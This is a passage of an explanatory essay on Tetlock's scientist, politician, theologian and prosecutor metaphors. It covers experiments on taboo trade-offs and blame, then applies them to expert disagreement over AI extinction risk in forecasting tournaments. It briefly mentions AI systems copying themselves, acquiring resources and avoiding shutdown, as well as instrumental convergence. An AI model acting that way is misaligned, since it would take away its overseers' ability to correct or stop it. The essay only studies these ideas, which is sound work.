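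The liberals argued that the company should not use the figures even if they were true. They were no more likely than other students to dispute the statistics or to claim that equal prices would bring in more money. The people who ignored the mix of engineers and lawyers had no moral reason to do so.

A fourth experiment asked 330 people to act as insurers. They set a price for a homeowner in a risky part of Columbus, Ohio, and some then learned that most residents there were Black. When given a chance to reconsider, 27 of 52 liberals lowered their price, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives. Liberals who discovered what they had done also became more eager to attend a rally for racial equality and to help find a missing student. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to repair the specific value they had damaged.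 The willingness to help find a student fits better with a rival theory, that people whose self-image has suffered will take almost any opportunity to feel good about themselves.

The last experiment concerned heretical counterfactuals, which are claims about what might have happened that undermine a sacred story. One was that Jesus would have developed a very different personality if Joseph had left Mary and he had grown up without a father. Christian fundamentalists rejected such claims much more firmly than other participants did, and felt more outrage at an author who endorsed them. But they had no special objection to the idea that an ordinary person would turn out differently if his father had left. They refused to apply the same reasoning to Jesus, whose life, in their view, followed a divine plan and could not have depended on chance.

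### How firm are the taboos?

People can often be persuaded to consider trade-offs they call unthinkable. A post on Econlib reports that about 90 per cent of the people Tetlock surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoptions. But opposition to organ sales softened when he convinced people that the sales would save lives, that the poor would have help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. These assurances make the choice look more like a trade-off between lives than one between lives and money.

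What people treat as sacred also changes over time. During the Civil War, wealthy Americans could pay someone else to do their military service, but the practice had become unacceptable by the First World War. By contrast, feudal lords who ran short of money began to sell land that their families had regarded as sacred.

Officials who trade lives for money can avoid outrage without changing anyone's mind. Tetlock reported in 2002 that vague justifications protect them. A minister who says that a safety barrier would cost too much per life saved is likely to provoke outrage, but one who says she weighed all the relevant considerations may avoid it, even if she did the same calculation. People seem to object partly to hearing about the trade-off. Vague justifications make it easier for governments to set budgets, but harder for voters to notice bad calculations.

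### The intuitive prosecutor

People who are outraged by a taboo trade-off are defending a particular value, whereas intuitive prosecutors enforce rules of every kind. According to Tetlock, people who think offenders are escaping punishment worry less about convicting the innocent and more about acquitting the guilty.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *I* the harm done by convicting an innocent person and *G* the harm done by acquitting a guilty one. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting when

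*p > I / (I + G)*

If a juror thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she should convict only when she is at least 91 per cent sure of guilt. If she comes to think it is only twice as bad, she need only be 67 per cent sure. Her verdict on the same evidence can therefore change without her misjudging that evidence.

In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) told 133 students that they would take part in two unrelated studies. In the first, most of them watched a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Some learned that the man was later punished, some learned that he escaped punishment on a technicality, and some learned nothing about his fate. In the second, the students judged four careless or reckless people who had no connection to the beating. One was a foreman who noticed a loose safety guard but kept the assembly line running,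 and a worker lost two fingers as a result.

The clip made all three groups about equally angry. But anger predicted how harshly students judged the foreman and the others only in the group that believed the attacker had escaped punishment. In that group, anger accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in harshness, compared with 3 per cent or less in the other two.

Goldberg and colleagues considered a more rational explanation, that the students had learned the world was unjust and adjusted their standards. They rejected it because no student reported a connection between the two studies, but people do not always notice what has influenced them. The finding is also about which students within each group were harsh, and does not show that the group whose attacker escaped was harsher on average. Goldberg and colleagues further claimed that anger made these students pay less attention to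 whether the harm was intended, but the evidence is a modest change in a correlation among only 29 people.

Using the same four stories, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock had found in 1998 that accountability removed the carry-over. People who expected to justify their judgments were just as angry after the film, but their anger no longer made them harsher. In 2007 Tetlock, Penny Visser and colleagues varied the mindset's supposed trigger and found that people became more punitive when they believed that offences were widespread and usually went unpunished.

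Liberals and conservatives both act as prosecutors, but for different offences. A conservative may refuse to hear a burglar's excuses but listen patiently to those of a company that broke a pollution rule, while a liberal may do the reverse. In the insurance experiment, the most outraged participants were liberals judging an executive who refused to sell policies in the mostly Black towns.

### Are these judgments mistakes?

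Tetlock defends harsh judgments on the grounds that they deter rule-breaking. If a manager accepts every plausible excuse for lateness, her staff will learn to produce plausible excuses. If she assumes that lateness shows a lack of effort, she will sometimes be unfair, but fewer people may be late. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the fundamental attribution error may not be an error in such cases. Refusing a trade-off can be useful in a similar way, because a friend who is known to refuse any reward for betraying us is more trustworthy than one who would accept a large enough reward.

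In *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, Tetlock asked managers to evaluate stories about decisions at work, some of which illustrated well-known biases. Conservative managers with a strong preference for firm answers were the most likely to defend overattribution, and they warned against the opposite mistake, failing to hold people responsible. Whether managers saw overattribution as a bias or a sensible policy thus depended partly on their politics.

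But the manager could deter lateness without holding a false belief about its cause. She could announce that she will penalise it whatever the reason, while privately accepting that a cancelled train was to blame. She would get the same deterrence and keep an accurate picture of her staff, which she will need when she decides whom to promote. Overattribution helps only if she could not bring herself to punish people she believed were innocent.

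The defence also doesn't fit the results of the film experiment very well. Punishing the foreman does nothing to deter the man who beat up the teenager, and the foreman's conduct was no worse because someone else had escaped on a technicality. Goldberg and colleagues concede that, by the usual standards of law, people should judge each case on its own merits. Outrage in defence of sacred values can do much more harm. Tetlock and colleagues describe the death sentence that Iran's leaders passed on the novelist Salman Rushdie as the ultimate expression of such outrage.

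### Do people blame first and find reasons later?

Some psychologists think that people behave like prosecutors much of the time, even when crime isn't rising. Alicke (2000) argues that observers react to a harmful act by immediately evaluating the person, then interpret the evidence to support the blame they already want to assign. He calls this blame validation. In his best-known experiment, from 1992, people judged a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They considered him more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although his driving was the same.

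Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose a more orderly account, in which people who notice something bad first ask whether someone caused it, and then whether he did so intentionally. If he did, they consider his reasons. If he did not, they ask whether he had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so. The foreman did not mean to injure anyone, but he deserves considerable blame because he had a duty to keep his workers safe and could have stopped the line. He would deserve little if he could not have known that the guard was loose. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, reports that people do blame others much less for harm they could not control.

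Results from Singapore and the United States partly support each side. In *From Wrongdoing to Imprisonment*, Singh, Simons and colleagues (2012) varied whether a criminal had an extenuating circumstance and how badly the victim suffered. The circumstance changed what people thought of the offender's character, then how much they blamed him, and then the prison sentence they recommended, which is the order Malle would expect. But the severity of the harm affected the recommended sentence directly, not through either judgment.

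The two accounts differ most clearly on how people respond to new information. If observers are looking for reasons to blame, they should accept evidence that makes an offender look worse more readily than evidence that excuses him. Andrew Monroe and Bertram Malle tested this in six experiments, published in 2019 as *People Systematically Update Moral Judgments of Blame*. Participants judged an offender, received new information about causes or motives, and judged him again. They lowered their blame for a good excuse as readily as they raised it for a bad motive, and the size of the change matched the strength of the information. This held even when a second task occupied their attention.

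Bias did appear in the sixth experiment, when people judged members of another group. Monroe and Malle believe that blame is usually fair because blaming someone can do social harm, and others expect the blamer to have good grounds. When nobody demands grounds, people can get away with being careless. Malle (2014) distinguishes blame as a private judgment from blame as a public act, which has its own social norms.

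This explanation is close to Tetlock's work on accountability, and it fits the finding that people who expected to justify themselves did not take their anger out on the foreman. It is also compatible with a prosecutorial mindset, since Monroe and Malle did not first convince their participants that offenders were going free. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the film, telling them that the attacker escaped, and then seeing whether they still blame the foreman less after learning of a good excuse.

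## What do the metaphors explain about arguments over AI risk?

Tetlock has studied how people argue about whether AI could destroy humanity. He co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in AI or other threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups exchanged arguments throughout the tournament, with incentives to share their best ones, but barely changed each other's minds.

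According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster's was 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar, who summarised these forecasts with the Institute, puts the median chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Yet *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the next few years.

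Karger and colleagues think that ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future would not have kept disagreeing so much. They find the result less puzzling if people look mainly for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon check their answers. A wrong forecast of next year's AI test scores will embarrass the forecaster next year, but the forecaster will probably not live to see a forecast for 2100 checked. As support, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

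The difference between near and distant forecasts has a simpler explanation. Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should predict little harm by 2024 and a great deal by 2100, however carefully they have reasoned. Misjudging other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because the right answer was available, but it may only mean that worried people tend to know other worried people. About 42 per cent of the specialists had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. If distant dates do encourage people to look for confirmation, they should do the same to the superforecasters, whose forecast of 0.38 per cent can't be checked any sooner.

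Some participants blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half the specialists dropped out. Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, as might happen if people were arguing like politicians in front of their own supporters.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation, including video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to investigate their dispute. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent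 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
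| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small fall in the concerned group's forecasts owed little to persuasion. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. Both expected very capable AI this century, but they differed over how quickly it would come to dominate, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.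 The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as our own, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. For example, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event. If the event would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, its absence should raise it to 29.7 per cent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether testers would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

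Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. An intuitive politician would follow their peers to stay in good standing, whereas an intuitive scientist would follow them because the peers had presumably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely, but they could not separate the two in their study. They mention motivated reasoning only as one of several possible influences.

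### How honest people can stay apart

Perhaps nobody in either group was reasoning badly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that ideally rational people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they started with the same priors, the probabilities they gave to claims before considering the evidence at hand. These two groups evidently started with different priors, so the theorem does not apply to them.

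Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how little a shared piece of evidence may do for them:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)*

A concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4, and a sceptic at 0.12 per cent has odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose both see a worrying test result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The concerned participant rises to 43 per cent and the sceptic to 0.36 per cent. Both have updated correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to more than 42. To reach 20 per cent, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and discussing arguments that everyone has already heard doesn't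 provide it.

The estimates may also be unreliable. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, and compares it to rolling a die with hidden faces. If one face certainly has a star and three others might, a cautious person could report a chance of one in six, while another person who knows the same things about the die, asked whether a star is possible, could answer four in six. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested how much less.

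When people start from different priors, four months of stubbornness is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is still possible, since a person may have acquired a prior by reading only writers whose views they liked.

### What happened to the forecasts

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and specialists had both expected much less progress in AI than occurred. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

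The specialists did better on AI, but this does not show that they are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-run risk they saw. Both groups also overestimated some changes, and were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Forecasters have since changed their views considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a newer panel that rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among specialists, who went from 7.86 to 8.06. Asked when AI would outperform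 strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century, superforecasters now expected it by 2047 and specialists by 2050.

In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, slightly higher than the specialists' 62 per cent. The median specialist put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

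People who were only defending their earlier positions would not have changed their views like this. Public commentators have revised their predictions in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks predictions of when AI will match human abilities. Nearly everyone who revised a date in 2025 made it later, and everyone who did so between January and April 2026 made it earlier. They could have revised their dates in the same direction because they were reacting to the same news, as scientists would, or because they were watching one another, as politicians would.

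### Do other experts change their minds more readily?

The failure to converge may not be damning, because scientists often hold their positions even when they argue in good faith. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One said that people do not change their minds much but become a little more open. None said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough.

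Unlike people arguing about AI, these scholars could run an experiment together and look at the result. They had also all finished or nearly finished a project, and those who quit one might have given more negative answers. Isch and colleagues suspect some motivated reasoning, but one of the neutral arbiters suggested, more charitably, that the results had usually shown both sides to be partly right.

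Experts may also disagree because some of them lack relevant knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gather resources. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

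Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation between the two was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who are already worried may read more about what worries them. Only about one in ten of the people he invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Participants' views hardly changed after Field gave them a short text to read, whether it was a warning about AI or a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study understood the arguments and still rejected them.

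When a short reading fails to change people's minds, that does not prove they are protecting a belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which an AI answered each conspiracy believer's own reasons with specific facts, and belief fell substantially and durably. Psychologists used to say that such people ignored evidence because they wanted to believe, but some of them had apparently lacked a relevant reply.

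### Two arguments and four frames of mind

Suppose a developer argues that her company should keep building advanced AI because less careful rivals will build it anyway, then learns that inspectors have confirmed that the rivals have stopped. Suppose also that a campaigner argues that companies should stop because nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, then learns that a method of control has worked in repeated independent tests. The table shows how each might respond in Tetlock's terms. The responses are hypotheses about frames of mind, and either person could adopt all four within a few hours.

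| Frame of mind | The developer | The campaigner | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Finds her case for building weaker | Finds his case for stopping weaker | The change matches the strength of the evidence, whoever is listening |
| Politician | Admits it to regulators but not to investors | Admits it to engineers but not to donors | The answer changes with the audience |
| Theologian | Says nobody may bargain away cures for the sick | Says nobody may gamble with humanity for gain | The comparison itself offends, whatever the odds |
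| Prosecutor | Suspects the rivals of hiding their work | Suspects the companies of rigging the tests | Suspicion eases once someone has punished a known cheat |

A single remark rarely shows whether someone is thinking like a scientist or a prosecutor, because a scientist should also doubt the tests of companies that have broken promises. But the scientist's doubts should be limited to those companies, while a prosecutor's may spread to an engineer who has nothing to do with them, as anger at the film spread to the foreman in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment.

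Refusing a trade-off is just as ambiguous. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone can reject almost any economic benefit because the expected harm outweighs it, without holding anything sacred. One could test this by asking whether they would reconsider if the risk were one in a billion, as an intuitive economist would, or resent the question, as an intuitive theologian would. Even then, some people may have a threshold above which they treat all risks alike. One sceptic in Rosenberg's study thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

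No study seems to have tested the theologian or prosecutor metaphor in disputes over AI. Karger and colleagues' results are relevant to what happens when feedback is remote, and the crux about peers is relevant to the politician, but nobody varied whether a trade-off was taboo or whether offenders had escaped punishment. Researchers could easily test the prosecutor by telling half of a group that a company had paid a heavy fine for breaking a safety promise and the other half that it had gone unpunished, then asking everyone to judge a careless programmer at an unrelated firm. To test the theologian, they could say that the same delay to AI would either lose money or lead to the deaths of patients waiting for new drugs, and compare how offended people were.

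### Charges of bad motive

People who argue about AI risk often accuse one another of bad motives. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. In October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to its own advantage.

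Critics accuse a company of protecting its profits if it opposes regulation and of shutting out its rivals if it asks for regulation, so they treat neither choice as innocent. A motive that explains both choices equally well doesn't help predict which one the company will make.

The same dispute appears in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion of the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter claimed that safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger. Another replied that anyone could "flip the sign" and say that developers gain by playing it down, or make the same argument about nuclear war or climate change. He accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap, but wanted more evidence before believing that it did.

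If a company's researchers gave higher estimates of risk in an anonymous survey than under their own names, that would suggest that their audience was affecting what they said.

Even that would not settle how dangerous AI is. A smoke alarm salesman has a reason to talk about fires, but fires are still a real risk. If he would give the same warning whether or not a house was at risk, his warning carries no information, and the owner should keep her earlier estimate of the risk rather than conclude that the house is safe. If he also points out a frayed cable, she can look at it herself, and his commission no longer matters. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word, for instance about the results of a test that a company ran in private.

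### What might help

The experiments on accountability suggest asking people to explain themselves before they take a public position, and to listeners whose views they do not know. Under those conditions, people criticise their own ideas in advance rather than bolster them. But most well-known figures in the AI debate took their positions long ago and know their audiences well. Isch and colleagues' respondents recommend neutral arbiters and junior researchers, who have less to lose by changing their minds. They also advise opponents to write down beforehand what they predict and what each result would mean.

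Scoring forecasts can help with questions that will soon have an answer. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning. But nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time for the score to be useful, and success on short-range questions has so far been a poor guide to who is right about the distant future. Demonstrations of what AI systems can do may help more. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study said they would revise their views if testers found dangerous abilities in working systems, and the concerned group said it would worry less if years passed without testers finding any.

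The psychologist Adam Grant's popular book *Think Again* (2021) adapts Tetlock's scheme, replacing the theologian with a preacher. His advice is simpler: people should spend less time as preachers, prosecutors and politicians and more time thinking like scientists, who treat their opinions as hypotheses. This is sensible advice for someone estimating how soon an AI system will be able to copy itself. Working as a scientist evidently doesn't guarantee this way of thinking, since none of Isch and colleagues' respondents conceded defeat.

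Tetlock thinks each of the four frames of mind meets a real demand of social life, so a society would lose something if everybody thought only like a scientist. Even with better forecasts, a government would still have to decide whether to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in exchange for new medicines, and who should have a say in the decision. And if a company promises to test its models before releasing them, somebody has to be suspicious enough to ask for the results.
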